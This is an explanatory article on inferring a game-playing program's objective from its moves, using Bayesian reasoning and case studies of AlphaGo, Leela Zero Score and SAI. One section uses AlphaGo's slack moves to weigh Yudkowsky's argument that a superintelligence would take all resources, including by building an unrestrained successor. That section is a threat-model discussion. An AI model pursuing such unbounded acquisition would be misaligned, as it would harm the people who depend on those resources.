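# Inferring an agent's training objective from its play style in games

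## What play can show about an objective

A program that learns to play a game adjusts itself to increase some quantity, such as the share of games it wins, its margin of victory, or its score in a video game. Observers see only the program's moves, and they have often tried to infer the quantity from them. Games suit this kind of inference because the rules define a win, every move is recorded, and the builders of some programs have published the quantity they trained the program to increase.

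Slack moves in Go, which give up points without changing who wins, can be consistent with more than one training objective. Suppose a program leads by 2.5 points with twenty moves to go. Twice in those twenty moves it makes a play worth one point less than another play on the board, and it wins by 0.5, the smallest margin the rules allow. Its builders may have trained it to win and given it no reason to collect spare points. But a program built to collect every point could leave the same record if it counted badly. So could a program that assumed a more dangerous opponent and gave up two points for safety it did not need. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie by half a point in 2017, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

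### How a Go program picks a move

In Go, one player has black stones and the other white, and they add one stone to the board at a time. Each tries to fence off empty areas, which count as points of territory, and to capture enemy stones, as Hassabis (2016) explains in *AlphaGo*. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents ties. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) defines the score as the territory difference minus komi, and Black wins if it is positive. A player who thinks the game is lost may resign, and the territory is then not counted, so the game has a winner but no margin to learn from.

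*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program trained with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end. Training aimed to increase this reward, which was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by forty. The program first learned to imitate strong human players. It then improved by self-play, in which the current version played against earlier versions of itself and the training procedure made the moves of won games more likely. The team also trained a value network to estimate the result from a position, using 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game. The network's output runs from −1 to +1, so −0.8 corresponds to a 10% chance of winning, the level below which AlphaGo resigned.

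AlphaGo uses search as well as value estimates to choose a move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic game program as a search function joined to an evaluation function. The search looks ahead, much as human players do in their heads, and the evaluation assigns a number to each position the search reaches. AlphaGo's tree search follows one line of play after another. It evaluates the position at the end of each line, partly with the value network and partly by quickly playing the game to a finish, then averages the results for each move that led there. It visits promising lines more often and finally plays the move it has visited most. If two moves both lead to certain wins, their averages are equal even if one move gives up a point, because the calculation doesn't include the margin of victory.

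### Three meanings of "objective"

The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes an agent to increase. For AlphaGo, that was a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game.

The *decision-time objective* is the quantity a program maximises when it picks a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, as estimating and optimising its probability of winning, so its decision-time objective matches its reward. The two can also differ. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) presents a Go program whose network learned only from who won, but which has a setting that can make it choose moves as if bonus or penalty points had brought the game level. A player that always treats the game as level tries to gain every point it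 can, and the paper calls the extreme version a "greedy score-maximizing agent". A spectator who inferred from its moves that it was maximising points would have identified its decision-time objective but not its reward, which depended only on winning.

A trained agent's *learned goal* is the outcome its behaviour steers towards, including in situations unlike its training. The idea is most needed for programs with no explicit decision-time objective. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, can play without search by drawing each move from its own probabilities, so it doesn't compute a maximum when it moves. Silver and colleagues found in 2016 that it won 85% of its games this way against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Training on wins gave the network habits that win, but only a changed situation can show whether those habits lead to winning itself or to something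 that accompanied winning in the training games.

A change of komi is a small test of this kind. AlphaGo's networks were trained with a komi of 7.5, while games on two large human servers used 6.5. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, White wins by half a point with a komi of 7.5 but loses by half a point with 6.5. A program trained at 7.5 and playing White at 6.5 can therefore steer into a lost endgame that it evaluates as won. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* reports that this mismatch has done harm in real play, citing a game that DeepZenGo lost to the professional Mi Yuting. One could equally describe such a program as having learned the goal "win by a 7.5 count" or as having the goal "win" and a false belief about the komi, since both would produce the same moves.

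An agent's moves are direct evidence about the objective it uses to choose them. In some programs this objective is explicit, and in others it is a goal the program learned in training. To infer the training objective from it, an observer must also assume something about how the program was built. SAI shows that the obvious assumption, that a program was trained on the same objective it uses to choose moves, can be wrong.

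A player's moves also depend on its skill. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) illustrates this with a maze that has two goals. No optimal player would take the paths drawn in the paper under any reward, but a player that looks only a few positions ahead would. An observer who assumed perfect play would therefore find no objective that explains them. An objective can also be mistaken for a lack of skill. Andy Okun, who reported from AlphaGo's 2017 matches in Wuzhen, writes that DeepMind had measured the strength of AlphaGo's versions by how many free stones one could give another. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, cautioned that these figures might not convert directly into human handicaps. Professional players suggested that this was because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when ahead, so a version with a head start may let its opponent catch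 up.

A player's style also depends on its beliefs about the opponent. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an agent as acting roughly rationally given its goal and beliefs, with the observer uncertain about the beliefs. The paper deals with beliefs about the agent's surroundings, which for a player include the opponent. A player who expects mistakes can risk a wild attack, while one who expects perfect replies will avoid it, even if both want only to win. Programs that learn by self-play have a similar built-in assumption about the opponent, since their estimate of a 99% chance of winning comes from games against themselves.

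### A move as evidence

Bayes' rule puts the inference in order. The observer lists candidate objectives, gives each a starting probability, and after every move updates:

P(objective | move) ∝ P(move | objective) × P(objective)

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies this rule to the goals of animated characters, starting from equal probabilities and updating after each action. With only two candidates, a win-maximiser and a margin-maximiser, odds are easier to work with. The new odds in favour of the win-maximiser are the old odds multiplied by the probability that a win-maximiser would make this move, divided by the probability that a margin-maximiser would.

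A move is therefore evidence only to the extent that its probability differs between the candidate objectives. If an agent with either objective would play it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however brilliant the move. Much strong play is probably like this, because a move that saves a large group of stones improves both the chance of winning and the margin. An observer learns more from distinguishing positions, where the best move depends on which of the two objectives the agent has.

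The probabilities have to come from somewhere. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that computes a reward under which observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so, cannot start without an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Perfect play is the simplest assumption, but a single error then rules out the true objective for good. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, makes better moves more likely without making them certain:

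P(move | objective) ∝ exp(β × value of the move under that objective)

The number β measures how reliably the player picks the better move. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the reward, so a move gives no evidence about the reward. As β grows without limit, the player almost always picks the best action (*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2018). *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that other possible models of the player assign different likelihoods to the same moves.

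### Two worked examples

In the first position, move A wins 99% of the time with an average margin of 1.5 points, and move B wins 95% of the time with an average margin of 12. A win-maximiser should prefer A, while a margin-maximiser should prefer B because its average margin is 10.5 points higher. In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) warn of a more extreme trade, in which an agent rewarded by score may prefer a small chance of a huge win to a large chance of winning by half a point.

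Neither player is perfect, so suppose the win-maximiser picks A 90% of the time and the margin-maximiser picks it 20% of the time. From even odds, one choice of A makes the odds 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, for the win-maximiser, a probability of 82%. Three such choices in three such positions raise the odds to about 91 to 1, or 99%. A single B is stronger evidence in the other direction, since it would change even odds to 0.1 / 0.8, or 1 to 8, giving the win-maximiser a probability of 11%.

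In the second position, both moves are certain to win, but one is slack. The win-maximiser has no preference between them, so suppose it plays the slack move half the time. The margin-maximiser plays it only by mistake, say 20% of the time. Seeing one slack move gives a ratio of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and a 71% probability that the agent is the win-maximiser. Five slack moves in a row raise the ratio to about 98 to 1 and the probability to 99%.

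So slack moves are evidence for a win-maximiser, because the other candidate would usually have kept the point. This holds even though keeping the point makes no difference to the win-maximiser's objective here. The evidence builds up slowly, because a win-maximiser that chooses at random will often keep the point too. It would make five slack moves in a row only about 3% of the time. Five slack moves in ten such positions is more typical, and gives odds of about 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, that the agent is a win-maximiser.

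### What the percentages rest on

All four choice rates are assumptions, and the second example depends on them more heavily. In the first example, the margin-maximiser picked the better move 80% of the time when 10.5 points were at stake, which under the Boltzmann formula means a β of about 0.13 per point. With the same β in an endgame where the slack move loses one point, the margin-maximiser would play it 47% of the time instead of 20%. Seeing one slack move would then raise the probability that the agent is a win-maximiser from 50% to only 52%. Using the 20% rate means assuming that the player is about ten times as sensitive to each point. That is plausible near the end of a game, when a strong program can read the remaining moves to the finish, but it needs checking.

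Close games offer a fairly direct way to check whether the program drops points because it counts badly. When one point could decide the game, under both objectives the program should keep every point, so any point it drops is an error. If it drops points as often in close games as in safe ones, it counts badly, and its slack moves are weak evidence about its objective. If it drops points only when safely ahead, bad counting is a poor explanation for those moves.

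It is also doubtful that a win-maximiser would split evenly between moves of equal value. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero's search selects moves. It picks the move with the highest average value plus a bonus, which grows with the probability the network gave the move beforehand and shrinks with each visit. When two moves have equal value, the bonus decides, so the search most often visits the move the network already favoured. Such a program may play the slack move nearly every time or hardly ever, depending on habits picked up in training. Five slack moves in one endgame may therefore come from a single habit, but multiplying the ratio five times treats them as five separate pieces of evidence.

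Bayes' rule divides the probability only among the objectives that the observer listed, so a poor candidate can reach 99% if the others fit the play even worse. The list could omit mixed objectives, which some programs do have. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a Go program whose search maximises the sum of a term for winning and a term for the score. A mixed player with a small weight on points would mostly choose the safe move A in the first example and keep the point in the second, because it can do so and still win.

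| Candidate | Picks A in the first position | Plays the slack move in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Win-maximiser | 90% | 50% |
| Margin-maximiser | 20% | 20% |
| Mixed, small weight on points | 80% | 20% |

With these rates and equal starting probabilities, three choices of A are no longer enough to identify the win-maximiser with confidence, since its probability is 58% and the mixed player's is 41%. Five slack moves in addition bring the win-maximiser back to 99%. Each slack move is weaker evidence against the margin-maximiser than each choice of A. But slack moves separate the win-maximiser from the mixed player far better, because those two differ widely in how often they make slack moves (50% against 20%) and only a little in how often they choose A (90% against 80%). Some pairs of rewards provably can't be separated by play in any position, however many games are observed.

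## AlphaGo: narrow wins and desperate losses

DeepMind reported in January 2016 that it had trained AlphaGo with a reward for winning. Two months later, the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. Observers therefore already knew the training objective, and they used it to explain two habits that puzzled them. AlphaGo made slack moves when it was ahead, and when it fell behind in the one game it lost, it made threats that Lee could easily refute. The objective permits both habits but doesn't fully explain either.

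### How AlphaGo learned and chose its moves

DeepMind trained the first policy network on 30 million positions from the online KGS Go Server to predict the human player's move. Silver and colleagues report that the network was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then used self-play to produce a network that beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games.

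The match program combined the two. Its search took move suggestions from the imitating network, because AlphaGo played better with those than with suggestions from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves. So the reward shaped how AlphaGo judged positions, because its value network was trained on self-play games, while human players' habits influenced which moves it examined.

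To judge a position, the search gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, in which a small, fast network played both sides to the end of the game. The rollout network took two microseconds per move and predicted the human move only 24% of the time. This describes version 13. The Seoul match used version 18, according to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, so some details may have changed.

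### Points given away

In the endgame of the second Seoul game, AlphaGo made a move that many commentators called a mistake because it gave up points for no visible return. Chouard (2016), reporting from the match for Nature in *The Go Files*, wrote that AlphaGo sometimes loses material because its objective is to maximise its chance of reaching a winning position, whereas human players tend to maximise territory. Andy Jackson of the American Go Association thought AlphaGo's odd-looking moves might have led Lee to underestimate the program early in the first game.

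All five Seoul games ended in resignation, so none has a final margin. For clearer cases, Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 on page 252 of Törmänen's book on AlphaGo, and more generally the book's games that did not end in resignation. They blame the win-or-lose reward. When the estimated chance of winning is very high or very low, it is nearly the same after a good move as after a slack one.

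Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank, found the same habit in Master, the version of AlphaGo that won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017. He said in the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017) that Master had a "disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and winning by the smallest possible margin. He was then starting to review 50 games that a later AlphaGo had played against itself, which DeepMind released in Google's *AlphaGo’s next move*. He reported that the program had changed dramatically, but its endgames still surprised him. In 2020 he told the American Go E-Journal that game 40 looked like a game between humans until it "gets weird in the endgame". He announced in the journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020) that game 44 ended with "a half point difference of course".

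Redmond's "of course" suggests that he had come to expect such results, but it doesn't establish how often they occurred. Two equally strong players will also produce many close games whatever their objective. Redmond explains in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 4* that the territory was close throughout the fourth self-play game and the correct variations themselves led to a half-point difference, so that result is not evidence of slack play. To show slack play, a reviewer has to find a larger lead and then the moves that gave it away.

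### Safety or indifference

Irpan (2016), who had used the same kind of search in his own research, wrote during the Seoul match that a move giving up free points has two plausible explanations. The program may have blundered, or its search may have found that the move raises the chance of winning, for instance by forcing a series of replies that settles part of the board. He called the second explanation consolidation and preferred it for game 2. VentureBeat explained the half-point win over Ke Jie in much the same way, with a headline saying that AlphaGo avoids risks.

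Bill Spight, a regular on the Go forum Life in 19x19, doubted that safety explained most of these moves. In the thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), he wrote that many plays these programs make when ahead "do not appear to be playing safe, they look silly", and that a smaller lead is more dangerous because a later mistake may be larger than the lead. Others replied that professionals also give up points to reduce uncertainty, and that a leader should avoid complications in which a program misreads. This is a good defence, but only of slack moves that simplify the game.

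Irpan's two explanations omit a third possibility, indifference, in which the slack move doesn't change AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning. The choice then depends on other factors, such as the policy network's tendencies and random variation in the rollouts. Moves chosen this way would look silly and no safer than the alternatives, as Spight described them.

An agent that is indifferent to its margin of victory would also often win by half a point, even though it doesn't prefer narrow wins. Suppose it is 2.5 points ahead and will have six more chances to lose a point. It loses the point with probability one half each time, but stops once its lead is 0.5, because losing another point would lose the game. Its lead falls to 0.5 unless it loses fewer than two points. It loses no points with probability 1/64 and exactly one with probability 6/64, so it wins by half a point with probability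 57/64, or about 89%.

A player that drops points by miscounting has no such limit. At the same rate of mistakes, it would drop three or more points in 42 of the 64 sequences and lose the game.

| Play over six rounds, from a lead of 2.5 | Leader wins by 0.5 | Leader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader indifferent, opponent keeps every point | 89% | 0% |
| Leader counts badly, opponent keeps every point | 23% | 66% |
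| Both indifferent | 12% | 0% |

The final margin depends heavily on how the opponent plays. Redmond's examples come mostly from self-play, where the losing side is the same program. Its estimated chance of winning is close to zero whatever it plays, so it should give up points as readily as the leader, and each point it gives up widens the margin. If each side has an even chance of dropping a point in each round, and the leader still protects its last half point, only 12% of games end with a margin of 0.5. The 89% figure therefore applies to a game against a human who fights for every point. If half-point results are the norm in AlphaGo's self-play, either the losing side held on to its points better than the leader or many of the games were close anyway.

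Indifference also requires near-total certainty about the count. Morandin and colleagues model the chance of winning as an S-shaped curve in the score, a simple version of which is 1/(1 + exp(−s × lead)), where a larger s means more certainty about the final score. With s = 5, a lead of 2.5 gives a winning chance above 99.999%, a lead of 1.5 gives 99.94%, and a lead of 0.5 gives 92%. A win-maximiser could therefore give up a point when ahead by 2.5 but should not when ahead by 1.5, so it would tend to win by 1.5. With s = 20, even a half-point lead gives a 99.995% chance of winning. Indifference is thus a good explanation for points dropped in the last moves of a game, when search can read to the end, but a poor one for points dropped earlier. The game 2 move came many moves before Lee resigned, so consolidation remains a reasonable explanation for it.

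Spight's point about later mistakes holds even if the program is indifferent, because its estimate can be wrong. Later in the thread, a poster called lightvector compared the value network's estimate to the chance of winning if both sides played fast, drunken amateur Go. He wrote that Zen, another strong program, had lost games because of such errors. It would misjudge one part of the board, give up points elsewhere that it seemed not to need, and then lose when the misjudged part went wrong. But he did not think programmers should work on the slack moves, because those moves lose a game only when the program has also misjudged the position. Better judgment would therefore prevent those losses too.

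AlphaGo's own estimates of its winning chances could show whether it played a slack move for safety or out of indifference. The reason was safety if its search gave the slack move a higher winning chance than the point-keeping move, and indifference if the chances were equal. DeepMind's engineers watched these estimates during the match, but the public learned little about them. Irpan recounts that during game 4 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explained on Twitter that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had been high and then dropped. That describes the game as a whole and does not compare a slack move with its alternative. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) reports that near the end of game 1, Redmond told the audience that it was "very close" while Hassabis shook his head. DeepMind has described AlphaGo's style as flexible and open-minded,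 which is too general to explain why it gave up a point in the endgame.

Without figures for individual moves, commentators tried to infer the program's estimate from its style. Reviewing a game between Master and AlphaGo Zero, Redmond felt that Master was "closing up shop", as it had when winning against humans. He suspected that it had misread a 60-move sequence, as the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) reports. On this interpretation, slack play indicates a high estimate, which may be mistaken. Irpan thought slack moves correlated somewhat with a high estimate, but that the link was far from clear-cut.

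### Game 4

AlphaGo built a strong lead in the fourth game in Seoul. Lee then played move 78 in the centre, AlphaGo answered wrongly, and by move 87 its estimated chance of winning had dropped. It then made a run of bad moves. It recovered some ground in the endgame, but not enough to win, and resigned.

The first failure was a reading error. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) reports that Redmond reviewed the game and became convinced that move 78 did not work. AlphaGo therefore had a good answer and missed it. Posters in the forum thread pointed to a likely cause: the program had put the probability of Lee's move at about one in ten thousand and so had spent little search on it. A program trained to maximise its margin would have needed the same answer and could have missed it the same way. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June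 2016 that the team had fixed the problem.

The moves that followed look more like a result of the objective. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who has his own Go program, SmartGo, singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that an opponent can easily refute and that lose points or future opportunities. Kierulf thinks AlphaGo's search found the refutations but also spent time on replies that ignored the threat, where the threat succeeded. Since the search averages over the replies it tries, the threat seemed to improve AlphaGo's chances.

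In an invented example, a quiet move gives AlphaGo a 12% chance of winning, while a threat gives it 5% if Lee answers and 90% if he ignores it. A search that spends 90% of its visits on the correct answer and 10% on other replies values the threat at 13.5% and plays it. A longer search with the same objective that spends 99% of its visits on the correct answer values the threat at 5.9% and plays the quiet move. Silver and colleagues note that this kind of search converges to optimal play as the number of simulations grows, so the averaging error comes from stopping early. Kierulf's remedy is to score the threat by the opponent's best reply instead of by an average.

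Irpan puts more weight on AlphaGo's lack of a model of Lee. It evaluated moves as if it were playing itself. A human in its place would have known that Lee would not fall for such threats, and would have limited the damage and waited for an opportunity elsewhere. Irpan had seen a small version of this in his own tic-tac-toe program. When its opponent had two ways to complete a row, it blocked neither and started a row of its own, because its only chance was that the opponent would miss both.

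That is reasonable in tic-tac-toe, where blocking one row loses anyway, but it fits moves 87 and 161 less well. AlphaGo could find the correct answers to its own threats, so it would have rejected those moves if it had accurately modeled an opponent like itself. Instead it simulated a weaker opponent, partly because the fast rollout network played both sides to the end of the game. So limited look-ahead and a poor model of the opponent's replies are largely the same fault in this game.

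The win-or-lose reward still contributed to the threats, because it did not penalise losing by more points. A margin reward would have penalised AlphaGo for each point lost to a failed threat, but it would not necessarily have prevented the threats. Suppose a threat loses 2 points when answered and gains 20 when ignored. If 10% of the search's visits go to replies that ignore it, the threat gains 0.2 points on average, so a margin-maximiser with the same search would play it over a quiet move that gains nothing. Perfect reading would not rule out futile threats under the win-or-lose reward either, because every move in a lost position has the value −1, whether or not it is a futile threat.

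Gambling when behind can also be sound play. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust describes a game of ten turns in which the player flips up to ten coins per turn, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail, and needs more than 5 points to win. The average score is zero under any strategy. A player who maximises the chance of winning stops flipping after reaching 6 points and gambles heavily when behind. This player wins 51% of games, compared with 31% for one who decides in advance to flip all 100 coins. The wins are typically narrow and the losses heavy. AlphaGo's record shows the same pattern, but its threats raised only its estimate of its chance of winning, whereas the coin player's gambles raise the chance itself.

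One test would be to run AlphaGo from move 86 with far more search. If the threats disappeared, limited look-ahead would be the main cause. Another is to change the komi inside the program until it evaluates the game as even, as SmartGo does, so that it plays to lose by less instead of relying on an unlikely win. Kierulf doubted that this would work for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned only who was ahead and not by how much. KataGo's score term rewards keeping points even when the predicted result is a loss.

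### Would a superintelligence leave anything over?

AlphaGo's slack moves later came up in an argument about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would leave people anything to live on. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to the claim that one would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking for that share to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. The fact that Arnault would hardly miss the money gives him no reason to hand it over.

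The argument assumes that some superintelligence would try to use all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky supports this partly with chess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, defends its pawns stubbornly. He claims that no equally simple version of Stockfish would be supreme at winning and still let its opponent take a pawn or two. He grants that one can imagine a version that gives up pawns once it is sure to win, but says that it is "not simpler to build". He thinks a general search through chess outcomes leads by default to defending every pawn, except when Stockfish sacrifices one to lure its opponent into a worse trap.

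A commenter who doubted the chess example cited Redmond's reviews of AlphaGo in reply. The winning side might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left and finish ahead by only 0.5, but the moves that gave up those points never lost it the game. The commenter noted that these moves did not seem to make the win safer either, and agreed with Redmond that the program gained nothing from the extra points.

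This is a fair counterexample to the general form of the chess claim. AlphaGo was the strongest player of its day, yet it stopped pressing for extra points once a win was secure, and it needed no added mechanism to do so. Its reward of +1 or −1 is about as simple as a reward can be, whereas Morandin and colleagues had to give their program an extra output and extra training games to make it collect points reliably. The example does not contradict the more modest claim that a strong player will fight for whatever it still needs to win, since AlphaGo did that too.

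How far this carries over to a superintelligence depends on whether its goal has a ceiling. A certain win is worth +1 to AlphaGo, the maximum, so extra points add nothing. Yudkowsky expects training to produce goals with many parts, at least one of which could always be satisfied a little better by using more energy. An agent with such a goal resembles a margin-maximiser, and AlphaGo's behaviour gives no reason to expect it to ease off. Even an agent whose goal has a ceiling might keep gathering resources as insurance, because it may never be certain that its goal is secure, whereas a Go game ends at a known point with a final result. Yudkowsky adds that an agent content with "enough" might still build a successor that is not, since that would also satisfy its goal, a possibility with no counterpart in a Go game.

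Indifference also differs from concern for the opponent. AlphaGo gave away points that didn't affect the result, and its opponent still lost. People hoping to survive on a superintelligence's leftovers would need it to have no use for the particular things they depend on. Yudkowsky says the essay is meant only to refute the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. AlphaGo's spare points don't support that inference, because AlphaGo gave them up due to the limit on its reward, not the size of the board.

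## Leela Zero Score and SAI: the same game with different objectives

AlphaGo is not publicly available, so outsiders cannot retrain it with a different reward and see whether its slack moves stop. A group of researchers instead worked with Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows the published design of AlphaGo Zero and that volunteers trained on their own computers between 2017 and 2021. The group built two variants for the 9×9 board. Leela Zero Score learned to predict the final score instead of the winner. SAI kept the win-or-lose training target, but the group varied the objective it used to choose moves.

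### Training on the score

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022), later retitled *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, tested a folk belief among programmers that an AlphaGo-style program learns badly if its target is the score. The team kept Leela Zero's architecture and replaced the win-or-lose result with the final difference in points, an integer between −81 and 81. The tree search then compared moves by expected score instead of winning probability. The team divided both the final difference and the expected score by 81 so that the existing search code could use them with few changes.

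Leela Zero can pass as soon as passing wins the game, and it can resign a lost game. Neither shortcut makes sense for a program that maximises its score, which should play on as long as it can still gain a point. The 9×9 board made the experiment practical. Pasqualini and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for self-play grows with the ninth power of the board's width, so 9×9 needs about 1/800 as much as the full 19×19 board.

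Each round of training began with 2,000 self-play games, from which the network learned to predict scores. The new network then played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them. Because networks were selected for winning, the training objective was slightly less focused on score than the program's name suggests. If anything, this selection should have weeded out networks that chased points at the expense of winning. The team enlarged the network four times and stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 rounds in a row had failed to produce a better one.

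### A 14–1 defeat

Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, played 15 games against the best network. He won all ten games in which the program searched 400 positions per move and four of the five in which it searched 20,000, although the program had a clear advantage several times.

The paper describes the program's style as "direct and aggressive". The program did not seem to give up a few stones for a better final result, and it failed to foresee sacrifices by Metta. Several times, in balanced positions, it tried to increase its margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost the game as a result. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that this last habit may be a direct effect of training on the score.

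Suppose a quiet move wins by half a point, while an attack wins by 30 points in 20% of the lines the search tries and loses by 5 in the rest. The attack averages 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points, so a search that averages scores would choose it. A win-maximiser would choose the quiet move, since the attack usually loses.

The reluctance to sacrifice is harder to trace to the objective. The paper's conclusion describes it as an inability to give up points for a better chance of winning, as one would expect of a margin-maximiser. But the paper's account of the games concerns giving up stones for a better final result, which a margin-maximiser should do. The agent's failure to see its opponent's sacrifices is a reading error under any objective.

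The losing attacks required both a score target and misjudgement. Go involves no chance, and every win has a higher score than every loss, so a program that read ahead perfectly would win every winnable position whether it maximised points or wins. The 20% and 80% in the example represent lines that the search has not resolved. With enough search, the program would find that the attack either works or fails.

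A score target makes some misjudgements more harmful. A half-point win and a half-point loss are opposite results for Leela Zero, but for Leela Zero Score they differ by only one point on a scale from −81 to 81. A network can predict scores well and still be off by two points, which is enough to get the winner of a close game wrong. This agrees with the paper's finding that the program was prone to mistakes when the outcome was close. The score target may also have made the search worse. Like AlphaGo Zero's, the search adds an exploration bonus to each move's value, and a bonus of the right size for winning probabilities could outweigh a five-point difference, which is only 0.06 after division by 81.

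Metta's description is also weaker evidence because he knew the network's target before he played it, and "aggressive" is the word one would expect him to use for a program that plays for points.

### How weak was it?

Pasqualini and colleagues measured Leela Zero Score's strength by playing it against SAI networks saved at different stages of training. They used Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap gives the stronger player 10 to 1 odds of winning. Leela Zero Score won 98.5% of its games against a SAI network rated about 2000, 92.5% against one at 2500, 48% against one at 3000 and 15.5% against one at 3500. The final comparison used 207 matches of 20 games each between networks of roughly similar strength.

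After the first 200,000 self-play games, Leela Zero Score stayed about 1,500 Elo points behind SAI, whose best networks were near 5,500. By the Elo formula, the best Leela Zero Score network would beat the best SAI network about once in 5,600 games. That figure is very imprecise because it comes from chaining together matches between near-equals, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

The new target changed the program's objective but also made it much weaker. Weak players of any kind attack too much and overlook sacrifices. The SAI networks rated about 3000 would have made a good control, because they were trained on wins and losses and were about as strong as Leela Zero Score. If a reviewer who did not know which program was which still found Leela Zero Score more aggressive than those networks, its target would explain the difference much better than its weakness would. The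 published comparison with SAI covers only strength.

A score target can make a program stronger rather than weaker. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two rewards for a tree-search program that plays Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles to build a map and score points. One version received +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, and the other received the difference in scores. With 400 simulations per move, the score version won 48 games to 2 when it moved second and 45 to 4 when it moved first. A short search may favour the score because two moves can lead to the same number of simulated wins but clearly different points. The two versions therefore differed in strength as well as in objective.

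### How SAI learns the score from wins and losses

SAI allows a cleaner comparison, because its team could change the objective without training a new network. Morandin and colleagues began with a question that Leela Zero's network cannot answer: how would the chance of winning change if the player received a few bonus points? The answer should rise with the number of points, approaching 0 when the penalty is very large and 1 when the bonus is. The S-shaped curve already applied to AlphaGo's leads has that property, and the team added the bonus points to the lead, with β in place of s:

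τ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here x is the number of bonus points that the player to move receives, including komi, and it is negative when the opponent receives them. If x = −α, the chance of winning is one half, so α is the player's expected lead on the board. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of winning:

τ / (1 − τ) = exp(β(α + x))

Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds by exp(β). Morandin and colleagues put the lowest meaningful β at about 0.01, for the start of a game on the full board, where one point changes the odds by about 1%. At the end of a game β is about 10, so one point multiplies the odds by about 22,000, enough to turn a near-certain loss into a near-certain win.

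The network outputs α and β instead of a single winning probability. Learning both from results is difficult because each game gives information only about β(α + x) at the komi used. With no komi, a two-point lead with β = 1 and a four-point lead with β = 0.5 give the same chance of winning, so no number of games at that komi could distinguish them.

The team solved this by replaying positions with a different komi. After a self-play game, the training program chose some of the game's positions at random, changed the komi so that the network rated each one as even, and played a new game from there. It played one such branch for every two complete games. If Black had a 20-point lead on the board, the new komi would be about 20, and Black would have to keep nearly all of that lead to win.

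SAI's training error compared the predicted winning probability with who won the game under that game's komi, and did not use the final margin. The network still learned to estimate the score from wins and losses. On a 7×7 board, its estimates in finished or nearly finished games were typically within half a point of the true difference.

### The two settings

When the leader is far ahead, the curve is almost flat, but SAI can use a steeper part by applying a hypothetical penalty to itself. Two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and μ, control the size of the penalty.

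Let p be the real chance of winning. For any number θ between 0 and 1, SAI computes a probability between p and 0.5, θ × 0.5 + (1 − θ) × p, and finds the komi, adjusted with bonus or penalty points, that would produce it. This is the real komi when θ = 0 and the komi that would make the game even when θ = 1. Setting θ to μ and then to λ gives the two ends of a range of komi values. SAI evaluates each future position by its average winning probability over that range.

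In a made-up position with β = 1, the player leads by 10 points after komi. One move keeps the whole lead, while a slack move reduces it to 8.

| λ, μ | Value of keeping 10 points | Value of the slack move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 1, 0 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

At λ = μ = 0, SAI only maximises its chance of winning, and the two points matter so little that noise in the search could hide them. With either of the last two settings, the slack move looks like a serious mistake.

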